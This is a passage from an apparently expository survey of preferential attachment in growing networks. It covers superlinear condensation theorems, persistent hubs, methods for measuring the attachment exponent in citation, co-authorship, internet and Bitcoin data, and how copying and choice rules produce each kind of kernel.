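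At or below γ = 1/2 the smaller holder always catches up, but it can take a very long time. Oliveira found that, for a starting total $t$ with a fixed unequal split, the time until the first reversal grows as $t^{1+1/(1-2\gamma)}$ below 1/2 and exponentially in $t$ at 1/2. For the 60/40 example, a normal approximation to the clocks gives a median total at the first reversal of about 1,000 units for γ = 0, 3,000 for γ = 1/4 and nearly 800,000 for γ = 1/2, where an observer could easily mistake the lead for a permanent one.

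Monopoly can also take a long time to become visible. Oliveira proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when γ is above 1, a holder with 52% of a large total will almost certainly never drop to 51%. Reaching 52% may be the slow part. From a fixed start, the chance that the eventual loser still has at least, say, 40% after $n$ units falls only as $n^{1-\gamma}$. At γ = 1.1, that chance only halves as the total grows from a thousand units to a million.

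The loser's final total has the same power-law tail. If both holders start with one unit and γ = 2, the loser ends with more than a hundred in about 0.8% of runs. For γ up to 2, the loser's total is always finite, but its average over runs is infinite because a few very close contests dominate it.

*Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) extends these results to any finite number of holders, each with its own kernel. Monopoly is certain if at least one holder's mean waits have a finite sum. A loser is a holder whose clock has not exploded when the winner's does. Among losers whose clocks would also have exploded, those with weaker feedback are more likely to have collected a great many units. A holder with strong feedback most likely loses because it waited a long time at a very small size, whereas a holder with feedback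 just above the threshold can reach a large size and still be far from exploding.

### Clocks that start at birth

In a growing network, each time a node's clock rings, a new node joins and its own clock starts. Rudas, Tóth and Valkó used such clocks to study the degree distribution in the sublinear case, where no clock explodes. Above γ = 1, every clock would explode if it ran long enough. With new nodes always joining, it is no longer obvious that any node ends up with nearly all the links, since a descendant might always overtake its ancestor.

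Oliveira and Spencer ruled this out in *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*. When a hub has $n$ links, the mean time left before its clock explodes is about $n^{1-\gamma}/(\gamma-1)$. A node that joins the hub then has only this long to gain its own links. For γ = 1.5 and $n = 10{,}000$, the time left is 0.02, so the newcomer has about a 2% chance of gaining any. In general, its chance of having at least $j$ descendants falls as $n^{-j(\gamma-1)}$. At γ = 1.5 this is $n^{-1/2}$ for one descendant, $n^{-1}$ for two and $n^{-3/2}$ for three. Only the last of these has a finite sum over all newcomers, so only finitely many nodes ever have three or more descendants.

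An infinite tree must contain either a node with infinitely many links or an endless path of descendants. Every node on such a path would have infinitely many descendants, which the calculation rules out. Some node must therefore gain infinitely many links, and there is only one such node because no two explosion times are equal.

The theorem describes the whole limiting network when each newcomer makes one link, γ is above 1 and a node with $x$ incoming links has weight $(x+1)^\gamma$. This weight equals $k^\gamma$ if the degree $k$ includes the node's own outgoing link. Let $m$ be the smallest whole number for which γ is above $1+1/m$. With probability one, the limit consists of a finite tree plus infinitely many copies of every rooted tree with at most $m$ nodes, all attached to a single node of the finite tree. Every finite tree, with any choice of that node, has a positive probability.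 For γ = 1.5, $m$ is 3 and there are four kinds of small tree: a single node, a node with one child, a node with two children, and a chain of three. For γ above 2, the only small tree is a single node. The theorem also covers kernels that stay within constant factors of $k^\gamma$.

Sethuraman and Venkataramani proved, for $A_k = k^\gamma$ with γ above 1, that the largest degree divided by the number of links tends to 1 with probability one. After some random time, the same node always has the largest degree, and every other node's degree stays bounded. They worked directly with the step-by-step changes in the counts, without embedding the process in continuous time.

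Winner-take-all is weaker in a growing network than in an urn. An urn has a fixed set of holders, and for any γ above 1, all but one of them eventually stop gaining. In a network with γ between 1 and 2, infinitely many links go to nodes other than the hub, although each of those nodes receives only a few. One node takes every link from some point on only if γ is above 2.

Athreya seems to have overlooked this difference. The 2007 paper states that every node's degree stays finite for 1 < γ ≤ 2, which contradicts both theorems above. Its proof correctly shows that no node receives every link from some point on. Athreya then infers that no node's clock explodes before the network stops growing, but this does not follow, because infinitely many new nodes can each receive a link or two while the hub's degree still goes to infinity.

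More irregular kernels can produce a network with no winner. Iyer and Lodewijks (2023), in *On the structure of genealogical trees associated with explosive Crump-Mode-Jagers branching processes*, gave conditions for an explosive network to contain exactly one node of infinite degree or exactly one endless path. In some of their superlinear models, where each node also has a fixed random fitness, the path occurs and every node's degree stays finite. Lodewijks (2024), in *A star is born*, proved that a single node wins under weaker conditions. *Explosion and non-explosion in pure birth Crump–Mode–Jagers branching processes* (2026) gives a kernel that depends on degree alone and produces an endless path. Such a kernel cannot be a plain power of $k$, by Oliveira and Spencer's theorem.

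### The node that is never overtaken

The threshold at 1/2 also holds for growing networks. The waits of any two given nodes are compared as in an urn, with the older node's earlier birth as a head start. The proof must also show that new nodes, which never stop arriving, do not keep taking the lead.

Dereich and Mörters proved that a permanent leader exists with probability one if $\sum 1/A_k^2$ is finite. If the sum is infinite, there is no permanent leader, and the lead passes to later and later arrivals. Their proof covers kernels that never decrease, are concave (each extra link adds no more weight than the one before) and are at most $x+1$ for a node with $x$ incoming links. Newcomers in their model bring a varying number of links.

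How much later the leader arrives depends on γ. For γ = 1/3, by Banerjee and Bhamidi's formula, the leader of a million-node network is roughly the 95th node to arrive, and that of a billion-node network is roughly the 260th. These estimates come from a limit law for the logarithm of the arrival number, so the true values could differ considerably. An early start also loses its value when γ is 1/2 or less, because the chance that the older of two given nodes has more links tends to one half as the network grows, whereas it stays higher when γ is above 1/2. Because this early advantage can persist, Banerjee and Bhamidi suggest looking for a network's first node among those that now have the most links.

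For networks with one link per newcomer, the most general conditions so far come from Iyer (2024), in *Persistent hubs in CMJ branching processes with independent increments*. Let $f(j)$ be the weight of a node that has received $j$ links. If $\sum 1/f(j)^2$ is infinite, there is no permanent leader. If it is finite, a unique permanent leader exists with probability one provided that, for some positive λ, the products

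$$P_i=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{f(0)}\right)^{-1}\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{f(1)}\right)^{-1}\cdots\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{f(i)}\right)^{-1}$$

have a finite sum over all $i$. These products measure how late a node's successive children arrive. A late child has more time to make up, so its chance of ever overtaking its parent is smaller, and the condition ensures that these chances have a finite sum. It always holds when the kernel grows no faster than linearly. For faster kernels, Iyer proved the same conclusion if $f(j)/(j+1)$ never falls below a fixed fraction of its earlier maximum. This covers every power above 1, and also kernels that barely exceed linear growth, such as $(j+1)\ln\ln(j+3)$.

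Together, the two results show that the kernel $k^\gamma$ produces a permanent leader exactly when γ is above 1/2. Iyer conjectures that a finite $\sum 1/f(j)^2$ is enough for a permanent leader under any kernel, but this has not been proved for kernels that fluctuate strongly.

Permanent leadership is harder to define if nodes can disappear. *Preferential Attachment Trees with Vertex Death* (Lodewijks, 2025) studies networks in which each step either adds a node or removes one, with both choices depending on degree. In what the paper calls the infinite lifetime regime, leadership is still persistent if one node keeps the top position for good. In the finite lifetime regime, Lodewijks instead compares the leader's arrival number with that of the oldest surviving node. Leadership counts as persistent if the ratio of the two does not tend to infinity, so the leader is always among the older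 survivors, even though its identity changes.

Measures of importance other than degree can also produce a permanent leader. Dey (2026), in *Persistent Hubs and Sharp Asymptotics in Eigenvector Preferential Attachment Trees*, replaced degree with eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high scores. If newcomers always choose by this score, one node eventually leads for good. Its degree grows as about $0.93\,t^{2/3}$, while the second-largest degree grows as about $1.93\,t^{1/3}$. In a network of a million nodes, the leader has about 9,300 links and the runner-up about 190. Despite this lead, fewer than 1% of the nodes link to the leader, and that percentage shrinks as the network grows.

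## Since 2001: measuring the exponent in citations, the internet and money

To measure γ, a researcher needs a record of when each link appeared. Suppose that in one month 1,000 nodes with ten links each gain 50 new links between them, while 100 nodes with twenty links each gain 10. The average gain is 0.05 for a ten-link node and 0.10 for a twenty-link node. Twice the links brought twice the gain, so γ = 1. In general, if the $N_k$ nodes of degree $k$ receive $M_k$ new links, then

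$$A_k \propto \frac{M_k}{N_k},$$

and γ is the slope of these values on logarithmic axes.

If the twenty-link nodes had gained 12 links instead of 10, the estimate would be 1.26. Chance could easily produce two extra links, which would make a linear rule look clearly superlinear. Real records contain far more links, but the kernels differ most at high degree, where there are always few nodes. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the noise, some of which introduce other errors.

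### From counts to a kernel

In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong, Néda and Barabási took the nodes present at one date and recorded which received links during a short later period, usually a year. The period has to be short because a node's chance of receiving a link also depends on the total weight of the other nodes, which changes as the network grows. To smooth the results, they summed the rates from degree zero to degree $k$. If the kernel is $k^\gamma$, this running total grows as $k^{\gamma+1}$, so $\gamma$ is the slope on a log-log plot minus one.

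The running total gives a smooth curve, but a constant in the kernel distorts its slope. For the linear kernel $k+1$, the total is $k^2/2+k$, which rises from 60 at ten links to 5,100 at a hundred. The average slope on log-log axes is 1.93, which gives an estimate of γ = 0.93. For $k+10$, the same calculation gives 0.60. Leaving the constant out of the fit can therefore make a linear rule look sublinear.

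In *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks*, Newman instead weighted each new link. A link to a node of degree $k$ added $N/N_k$ to the tally for that degree, where $N$ is the number of nodes at that moment and $N_k$ is the number with degree $k$. If degree makes no difference, the tally averages 1 per link for every $k$. The weighting corrects for changes in the number of nodes of each degree, so links from different moments can be combined in one estimate.

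Sheridan and Onodera (2017), in *A Preferential Attachment Paradox*, point out that this measure had a design flaw, which researchers corrected only years later. It averaged over the whole period, even for degrees that no node had for part of that time. If nodes with 500 links exist only during the last tenth of the period, they can receive links only then, so the estimate for degree 500 is a tenth of what it should be. The corrected measure averages, for each degree, only over the links that appeared while nodes of that degree existed.

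Newman's weighting also assumes that the average weight per node stays constant. PAFit, a method by Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, does not need this assumption. It looks for the kernel that makes the observed sequence of links most probable. Leaving aside a term that smooths the result, the best weights satisfy

$$A_k = \frac{M_k}{\sum_t N_k(t)/W(t)}, \qquad W(t)=\sum_j A_j N_j(t),$$

where the first sum runs over all new links. The denominator measures opportunity: it is large if many nodes had degree $k$ while the competition was weak. Because $W$ depends on the unknown weights, the program starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. Massen and Doye, in *A self-consistent approach to measure preferential attachment in networks*, also work from the expected gains at each degree, but they assume that the kernel is a power of $k$. PAFit leaves its shape open.

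*Choosing to Grow a Graph* (Overgoor, Benson and Ugander, 2019) treats each link as a choice among the available nodes, much as economists model a commuter's choice between bus and car. If a node of degree $k$ has appeal $\gamma\ln k$, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its appeal, then that chance is proportional to $k^\gamma$. The coefficient on the logarithm of degree is therefore the attachment exponent. Researchers can add terms for age, subject or shared contacts, so that $\gamma$ measures the effect of degree among nodes that are alike in those respects.

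The measured exponent can depend as much on the method as on the data. *The transition towards immortality* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2013) cites a study that applied four methods to citations between US patents and obtained exponents from 1.12 to 1.38.

### Citations: linear on average, superlinear within a year's papers

Jeong and colleagues measured citations to 1,736 papers that *Physical Review Letters* published in 1988. The exponent averaged 0.95 ± 0.1 over eight different years.

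Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* used a much larger record, with 353,268 papers and 3.1 million citations from 1893 to 2003. Redner compared each paper's citations up to the end of 1999 with its citations in 2000. The relationship was close to a straight line, especially for papers with up to about 100 citations, and the constant in the kernel was between −0.28 and 0.37. Running totals gave slopes of 1.91 to 2.05, which correspond to γ between 0.91 and 1.05.

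A linear kernel should produce a power-law tail, but the citation counts in this record look more like a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. Sheridan and Onodera rebuilt the dataset and tested both forms, counting P below 0.10 as a failure. The log-normal passed for papers with at least 20 citations (P = 0.33), while the best power law, with ν = 2.87 for papers with at least 44 citations, failed (P = 0.01).

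Sheridan and Onodera trace the conflict to Redner's comparison of two long periods, which is too coarse to separate a linear kernel from one that gives a log-normal. With shorter time steps and the corrected form of Newman's measure, they found attachment rates compatible with the log-normal. A kernel that gives a log-normal need not differ much from a linear one. In steady growth without ageing, the number of nodes above degree $k$ divided by the number at degree $k$ is proportional to $A_k$. For a log-normal tail, this ratio grows roughly as $k/\ln k$, which is close to a power law with an exponent of about 0.8 between 100 and 1,000 citations.

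Golosovsky and Solomon obtained a higher exponent by following papers of a single age. They tracked 25 years of citations to 40,195 papers published in 82 physics journals in 1984. For each year, they sorted the papers into about 40 groups by citations so far and averaged the next year's citations in each group. The exponent rose from 1 to 1.28 as the papers aged, while the constant stayed at about 1.1.

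Running totals from the same papers gave an exponent of 1, with an uncertainty of 0.05. To decide between the two results, Golosovsky and Solomon calculated the constant and the overall citation rate a second way, from the average number of citations and the share of papers still uncited. These values matched the group averages and clearly disagreed with the running totals. Summing works badly for yearly citation counts because they are small whole numbers with a very lopsided spread.

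Age probably explains part of the gap between these results and Redner's. In the 1984 papers, the citation rate for papers with the same number of citations falls with age $t$ in years as $3.3/(t+0.3)^2$, or about eightfold between year 5 and year 15. Under a linear rule, a fifteen-year-old paper would therefore need about eight times as many citations as a five-year-old one to gain new ones equally fast. Highly cited papers tend to be older, so a sample of mixed ages gives a flatter kernel than a sample of one age.

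Ageing also explains why a superlinear exponent has not given one paper nearly all the citations. Suppose a paper has $k_0$ citations after its first few years, at time $t_0$. With δ = γ − 1 and a rate factor $A(t)$ that depends on age, its later count, leaving out chance, is

$$k(t)=k_0\left[1-\delta\,k_0^{\delta}\int_{t_0}^{t}A(s)\,ds\right]^{-1/\delta}.$$

As in the growth law for superlinear networks, the count grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. Because the rate factor falls as $1/t^2$, the integral stays finite, and only papers with many early citations can reach that point. Golosovsky and Solomon found that most papers have a citation lifetime of 6 to 10 years, but the citation rate of papers with more than about 600 citations after 25 years showed no sign of slowing.

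A linear kernel with more flexible ageing may fit just as well. According to *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014), Eom and Fortunato used a linear kernel whose constant changes over time to reproduce the *Physical Review* citation distribution and sudden bursts of citations.

### Co-authors, actors and the internet

For co-authorship, the nodes are scientists and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Jeong and colleagues found γ = 0.79 ± 0.1 in neuroscience. Newman found 1.04 ± 0.04 for biomedical authors in the Medline database and 0.89 for a physics preprint archive. (The printed error for physics is ±0.98, probably a misprint, since it would make the estimate useless.)

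Part of the disagreement may come from the range of degrees each study fitted. Newman fitted only the part of the curve where the rate rises. Beyond about 150 collaborators in physics and 600 in biomedicine, the rate falls, which Newman attributed to the limited number of people anyone can work with. The flaw in the original measure would also lower the rates at high degree, so some of the decline may be artificial. Jeong and colleagues fitted a single power to the whole curve, so any levelling off would reduce their exponent.

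Jeong and colleagues measured an average exponent γ of 0.81 ± 0.1 for film actors linked by shared films. That should give a stretched exponential, yet a power law fitted the degrees better. When actors made their first film, γ for their links to established actors was between 0.7 and 1. The chance of a new link between two established actors was close to proportional to the product of their degrees, as a linear rule requires. To explain the power law, Jeong and colleagues suggested that links between established actors may shape the tail, because they far outnumber the others.

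For the internet, Jeong and colleagues found γ = 1.05 from one year of growth and reported no margin of error. One year of data is not enough to distinguish a linear kernel from Zhou and Mondragón's slightly superlinear one.

| What gains links | Size of the record | γ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in one journal, 1988 | 1,736 papers, 83,252 citations | 0.95 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
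| *Physical Review* papers, 1893–2003 | 353,268 papers, 3.1 million citations | 0.91 to 1.05 | Redner |
| Physics papers of 1984 | 40,195 papers over 25 years | 1, rising to 1.28 | Golosovsky and Solomon |
| Neuroscience authors | 209,293 people, 3.5 million links | 0.79 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Biomedical authors | 1,648,660 names | 1.04 ± 0.04 | Newman |
| Physics authors | 58,342 names | 0.89 | Newman |
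| Film actors | 392,340 people, 33.6 million links | 0.81 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Internet autonomous systems | 12,409 nodes, 13,445 links | 1.05 | Jeong and colleagues |

### Forty-seven online networks

Kunegis and colleagues applied one method to 47 online networks of seven types. They found γ below one in 33 networks and above one in the other 14, and the type of network largely predicted the result.

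| Type | Example | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Followers on Flickr | 5 | Sublinear |
| Rating | Films on Netflix | 10 | Sublinear |
| Communication | Emails at Enron | 5 | Sublinear |
| Tagging | Tags on CiteULike | 6 | Sublinear |
| Wiki editing | Edits to Wikipedia pages | 13 | 7 sublinear; 5 Wikipedias and the French Wiktionary superlinear |
| Direct interaction | Scientists who publish together | 4 | Superlinear |
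| Indirect interaction | Songs played on Last.fm | 4 | Superlinear |

The networks with the highest exponents, between 1.3 and 1.5, include songs and bands on Last.fm and face-to-face contacts in two small groups. Kunegis and colleagues suggest that other forces, such as shared norms among Wikipedia's authors, may also affect superlinear networks, but they did not test this.

The fitting method may account for some of the pattern. They added 0.1 to each node's number of new links, took the logarithm and fitted a straight line. Suppose the true rule is linear, and nodes with no earlier links gain 0.03 links on average while nodes with one earlier link gain 0.06. Nearly all of these nodes gain no links, so they enter the fit as the logarithm of 0.1. If the gains vary randomly around their averages, the slope between the two groups is 0.1 instead of 1. If the average gains are one and two links,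 the slope is 1.3. A linear network can therefore look sublinear if most nodes gain no links, and superlinear if a typical node gains one or two.

This can't explain every case, because adding 0.1 makes almost no difference in one of the contact networks, which has 96 people and more than a million recorded contacts. For the sparser networks, though, the boundary between sublinear and superlinear is less certain than it appears in the table.

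### Bitcoin: payment links and money held

Bitcoin's public record allows the same kind of measurement for payment links and for money. Kondor and colleagues analysed 17.4 million transactions up to May 2013, which formed 44 million links between 13.1 million addresses.

Because the number of competing addresses changes over time, Kondor and colleagues handled each new link separately. For each one, they used a trial exponent to compute the share of total weight held by addresses with no more payers than the recipient. If the exponent is right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is too low, too many fall near 1, because well-connected addresses receive more links than the kernel predicts. The researchers chose the exponent that minimized the largest gap between the observed distribution and an even one.

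For payment links, the best value of the exponent was about 1. The study gives no error, but the nearest alternatives it shows are 0.85 and 1.1, so the estimate is perhaps accurate to within 0.1. It applies only to addresses that already have a payer, because this kernel gives zero weight to addresses without one.

The in-degree distribution is consistent with a linear rule. Its tail exponent $\nu$ is 2.18 and the network has about 3.4 links per address ($m$), so Price's formula $\nu = 2 + c/m$ gives a starting weight $c$ of about 0.6, close to the value of 1 that Price assumed for papers.

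For balances, the exponent of about 0.8 is only a rough average, but every kernel that favoured large balances fitted much better than γ = 0. Two simpler calculations gave similar values. Among addresses whose balance rose during a month, the typical increase was proportional to the starting balance raised to the power 0.857. The distribution of balances fitted the stretched exponential expected under sublinear attachment, with γ = 0.873.

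The three values agree fairly well, but each has problems as a measure of how money accumulates. The first method counts every unit of a payment separately, so a few large transfers can dominate the result. The monthly figure leaves out losses, and many addresses lost everything within a month. Wallet programs commonly move unspent money to a new address after a payment, so an emptied address does not necessarily mean its owner is poorer. Only about one million of the 13.1 million addresses held any money. The stretched exponential comes from a theory in which holders never lose links, but holders of money can lose it.

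An address with more payers usually holds more money. Average balance grew as the 0.617th power of the number of payers, so addresses with twice as many payers held about 50% more money on average. But the relationship is loose, with a rank correlation of only 0.28, so an exponent for payment links is weak evidence of how fast the recipients grow rich.

*Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies* extends the record to the end of 2023, with about a billion transactions, but does not estimate an exponent. It describes the 2013 result as sublinear network growth, although that result was about balances, not links. In recent years, the top 1% of addresses by incoming links received about half of all incoming links.

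Its evidence that the richest ten have pulled ahead is weaker than it appears. The measure divides the average holding of the top ten by the average over all addresses, so it doubles if the number of addresses doubles and the top ten keep the same share. The yearly network grew from 2,873 addresses in 2009 to 148 million in 2023, so the ratio could have risen about 50,000-fold without any increase in the top ten's share.

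The study also found that the same addresses tend to stay in the top ten from year to year, and that more and more of them belong to exchanges. Stable leadership does not identify the kernel either, since any γ above 1/2 can produce a permanent leader.

### Why the final distribution does not settle γ

Without dates for the links, the evidence is weaker still. The most-cited paper in the record of 783,339 papers fits either γ ≈ 0.86 or ν ≈ 2.5. Krapivsky and Redner found the same ambiguity among 24,296 papers from *Physical Review D*, where the top paper, with 2,026 citations, fits either γ ≈ 0.7 or ν ≈ 2.3. Each rule's formula for the largest degree has one free exponent, so a single top paper can always be made to fit both.

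The value of 0.86 also looks like a slip. Putting the larger record's figures into the sublinear formula, $(\ln t)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, gives γ ≈ 0.71. Neither formula includes constant factors, which matter a lot at these sizes.

There has been a longer dispute over whether whole degree distributions follow a power law. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks for power-law tails. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, and for most networks a log-normal fitted as well or better. Voitalov and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free networks well done* that a pure power law is too strict a standard. They required only that the tail approach a power law at high degree, allowing for slowly changing corrections, and by that definition scale-free networks were not rare. Serafino and colleagues (2021), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size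 effects*, compared samples of different sizes from about 200 networks. In many of them, the limited number of nodes could explain the departures from a power law, though social and transport networks often departed further.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A definition that concerns only very high degrees is hard to refute with a finite network, while a strict test can reject a network for small deviations that have little to do with its hubs. Neither meeting nor failing these criteria determines γ, because ageing can bend the tail of a network that grows by a linear rule, and a slightly superlinear network can show a power law throughout its preasymptotic regime.

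### Quality, age and promotion

Knowing when each link formed rules out many mistakes, but it does not show why one node gains more links than another. De Blasio and Aalen's network had no feedback, yet it looked like preferential attachment over a single interval. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, derived the kernel that a researcher would measure in such a case. In this model, all nodes are the same age, and each has a fixed quality and gains links at random at a rate proportional to that quality. The rate may fall with age in the same way for all nodes.

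A node's link count then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean Λ is proportional to its quality. For this distribution, Λ times the probability of $k$ links equals $k+1$ times the probability of $k+1$ links. Averaging over all nodes that have $k$ links gives

$$\langle\Lambda\rangle_k=(k+1)\,\frac{N_{k+1}}{N_k}.$$

Future gains are proportional to Λ, so this is the kernel that the researcher would measure. If quality varies widely, nearly as many nodes have 51 links as have 50, and the ratio of the two counts is close to one. The measured kernel is then approximately $k+1$, Price's linear kernel, even though the network has no preference for degree.

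Golosovsky simulated 400,000 such nodes with log-normal quality and recovered a linear kernel. The constant fell from 3.5 to 0.55 as the standard deviation of the logarithm of quality rose from 0.5 to 1.8. For papers in physics, economics and mathematics, he estimated a standard deviation of 1.1 and measured constants close to 1, in line with the calculation.

A measured γ near one is therefore weak evidence of feedback. Other data also point to differences in quality. Under the basic linear rule, the degrees of nodes of the same age should follow an exponential distribution, but those of papers and Wikipedia pages of the same age vary much more.

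Golosovsky acknowledges that fixed quality does not produce an exponent clearly above one. But papers may also age at different speeds. A method that stays useful for decades has already gathered more citations, and will gather more in future, than a result that others soon replace. This difference would raise the measured exponent as the papers get older, even without feedback, and the exponent for the papers of 1984 did rise in this way. The model of Wang, Song and Barabási combines a linear kernel with a separate quality and ageing curve for each paper, though Golosovsky objects that it has too many adjustable parameters.

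Differences between fields add to the problem of age. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) considers whether preferential attachment describes citations well within a subfield but not across the whole literature. Subfields start at different dates, so a paper with 50 citations may be a leading work in a new subfield or an ordinary one in an old subfield. A kernel fitted to all subfields together averages over papers with very different chances of being cited again.

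Promotion by a platform can have the same effect as quality. Suppose a site keeps a tenth of its items on its front page, where users are ten times as likely to find them, and users ignore popularity. By the time the other items have 10 links each, the promoted ones have about 100. The promoted items again gain ten times as many links in the next month, so the measured exponent is 1. If the site then puts different items on its front page, the previously promoted ones stop gaining links faster than the rest and the exponent drops to zero, although users behave as before.

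If the site ranks items by their past links, the feedback is real, but γ describes the combined effect of the ranking and the users' choices, so a change to the ranking formula could change γ. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know which items each user saw, and most public records do not include this. With such data, a discrete-choice model can limit the comparison to the items on the user's screen. Without such data, PAFit's later version can help partly, because it estimates a fixed quality for each node along with the kernel. This can account for steady promotion, but not for promotion that begins or ends during the period.

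## Since 2001: how individual choices produce each exponent

Measured kernels are often close to linear, even though an author choosing references does not know every earlier paper's citation count or calculate powers of those counts. Simple habits can produce such kernels, and small changes to those habits can move growth towards condensation or away from it.

### Copying a link

Authors often copy references from the papers they read. Krapivsky and Redner turned this habit into a growth rule called redirection. A newcomer picks an existing node uniformly at random. It links to that node with probability $1-r$, and with probability $r$ it links to the node's parent, the one that the chosen node linked to when it joined.

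A node with $k$ links has one parent and $k-1$ children, and a newcomer can reach it directly or through any child. In a network of $t$ nodes, its chance of getting the link is

$$\frac{1-r}{t}+\frac{r(k-1)}{t}=\frac{r}{t}\left(k+\frac{1}{r}-2\right).$$

This is the shifted linear kernel $k+w$ with $w = 1/r-2$, for which ν = 3 + $w$, so

$$\nu = 1+\frac{1}{r}.$$

At $r = 1/2$ the constant is zero and ν is 3, as in a Barabási–Albert network with one link per newcomer. A node with ten links gets the next one with probability $1/(2t)$ directly and $9/(2t)$ through its nine children. The total is $10/(2t)$, which matches the linear rule's $k/(2t)$ even though the newcomer has looked at only two nodes.

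More copying makes the tail heavier, with ν falling from 5 at $r = 1/4$ to 2.1 at $r = 0.9$. A hub with degree $k$ gains the next link with probability of about $rk/t$, so its degree grows as $t^r$. For any fixed $r$ below 1, its share of the links shrinks towards zero.

Vazquez gets a similar formula for someone who surfs from page to page, following a link with probability $q$ and otherwise jumping to a random page. In an approximate calculation, ν is $1+1/q$, regardless of how many of the visited pages the surfer links to. The web's measured ν of 2.1 would require $q \approx 0.9$. In a more thorough search, the newcomer links to a random node, to everything that node links to, to everything those nodes link to, and so on. A node's chance of gaining a link is then proportional to its incoming links plus one, and ν is 2. For this search to give ν = 2, newcomers must make more and more links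 as the network grows.

### What local copying can and cannot do

Alan Gabel and Sidney Redner let the redirection probability depend on the parent's degree $b$. In *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth*, they set it to $b^{\gamma-1}$ with γ below one, so newcomers are less likely to copy a link to a popular parent. The weight of a node with $k$ links is then

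$$(k-1)\,k^{\gamma-1} + \text{a term between 0 and 1} \;\approx\; k^{\gamma}.$$

For γ = 1/2, a parent with 25 links gets one in five of the newcomers that pick its children. A parent with 100 links gets one in ten, so with four times the links it has only about twice the chance of gaining another. Simulations of 100 networks with 100 million nodes each gave sublinear kernels, and the agreement was best for γ just below one.

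The same approach fails above γ = 1. A newcomer can reach a node in at most $k$ ways, through the node itself or one of its children. Redirection can at most make each route certain, so the node's weight grows at most linearly with $k$. Redirecting to grandparents as well does not help, because a superlinear kernel would require a node's average number of grandchildren per child to keep rising with its degree. A hub linked to most of the network would then have more grandchildren than there are nodes. Gabel and Redner suggest that this is why researchers find so few superlinear networks.

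The argument applies only to very high degrees. For example, if the redirection probability is $b/(b+100)$, a node with 60 links has more than five times the chance of a node with 20, so attachment is clearly superlinear over that range.

Ruling out a kernel does not rule out condensation. *Highly Dispersed Networks Generated by Enhanced Redirection* (Gabel, Krapivsky and Redner, 2013) studied a redirection probability of $1-b^{-\lambda}$, which approaches 1 as the parent's degree $b$ grows. The kernel is still linear at high degree, but a hub with $k$ of the $t$ links gets the next one with probability of about $k/t$, its present share, so that share stops shrinking. Several hubs can each keep a fixed fraction of the links, and early chance events determine those fractions, as in Pólya's urn. With λ = 3/4, the largest hub in 1,000 simulated networks of 1,000 nodes had anywhere from 154 to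 963 links. For λ below about 0.4, the hubs may become clear only at astronomically large sizes, according to the same paper.

An even simpler rule, which doesn't use degrees, has the same effect. Each newcomer picks a random node and links to one of that node's neighbours at random, either its parent or one of its children. *Random friend trees* (2024) proves that hubs with a fixed share of the links appear with probability one, and that nearly all other nodes keep a single link. A newcomer that picks a node with one link always links to that node's only neighbour. A newcomer that picks a hub with $k$ links has only a $1/k$ chance of linking to any particular neighbour.

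### Taking the best of several candidates

People often compare a few options before choosing. The effect of this depends mostly on how they find the options.

In *The power of choice in network growth* (2007), D'Souza, Krapivsky and Moore let each newcomer draw $d$ candidates uniformly at random and link to the one with the most links. The degree distribution follows a power law only up to a degree of about $d$ and then falls exponentially. A hub can gain a link only if it is among the candidates, and in a network of $t$ nodes the chance of that is at most $d/t$, however many links the hub has.

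If candidates come up in proportion to their degree, a few comparisons are enough for condensation. Malyshkin and Paquette (2014), in *The power of choice combined with preferential attachment*, proved this for newcomers that draw $d$ candidates by the linear rule and link to the best connected. A hub with $M$ of the $n$ links has a fraction $M/2n$ of the link ends. It gets the new link unless all $d$ draws miss it, so

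$$\frac{dM}{dn} = 1-\left(1-\frac{M}{2n}\right)^{d}.$$

For a small share $x = M/n$, the right-hand side is about $dx/2$. With three candidates this is $1.5x$, which exceeds the hub's present share, so the share rises. The share settles where $1-(1-x/2)^d = x$, at 76% of all links for three candidates, 91% for four and 96% for five. With two candidates, the right-hand side is $x - x^2/4$, just below the present share. The hub's share then falls as $4/\ln n$, to about 29% at a million nodes and 19% at a billion. Under the plain linear rule, the largest hub among a million nodes has 0.14% of all links.

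The model has a permanent leader for any $d$ of two or more. For $d$ above two, only that leader keeps a fixed share, and the degrees of all other hubs grow more slowly than the network, according to *High degree vertices in the Power of Choice model* (2016).

Newcomers can also find their candidates by redirection. In *Choice-Driven Phase Transition in Complex Networks* (2013), they find two candidates this way and link to the better connected. A hub with a share $h$ of the links is missed by one search with probability $1-rh$, so its share settles where

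$$1-(1-rh)^2 = h, \qquad h = \frac{2r-1}{r^2}.$$

A hub with a fixed share exists only if $r$ is above 1/2. At $r = 2/3$ the formula gives the hub a 75% share, and 50 simulated networks of 100 million nodes gave 75.03 ± 0.12%. With $d$ candidates, the same calculation gives a threshold of $dr = 1$. This threshold also covers Malyshkin and Paquette's result, because drawing candidates by the linear rule is the same as redirection with $r = 1/2$.

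Several other versions have proven conditions:

- **A lower-ranked candidate.** Linking to the second or third best candidate can still produce condensation, but only above a threshold number of candidates, as *Preferential attachment with choice* (2014) shows. For the second best, the balance equation puts the threshold at seven.
- **A growing shortlist.** When newcomers draw candidates by a sublinear kernel and the number of candidates increases with the network, the largest hub can have a vanishing share, a fixed share or nearly all the links, depending on how fast the shortlist grows. *Sublinear preferential attachment combined with the growing number of choices* (2019) proves this.
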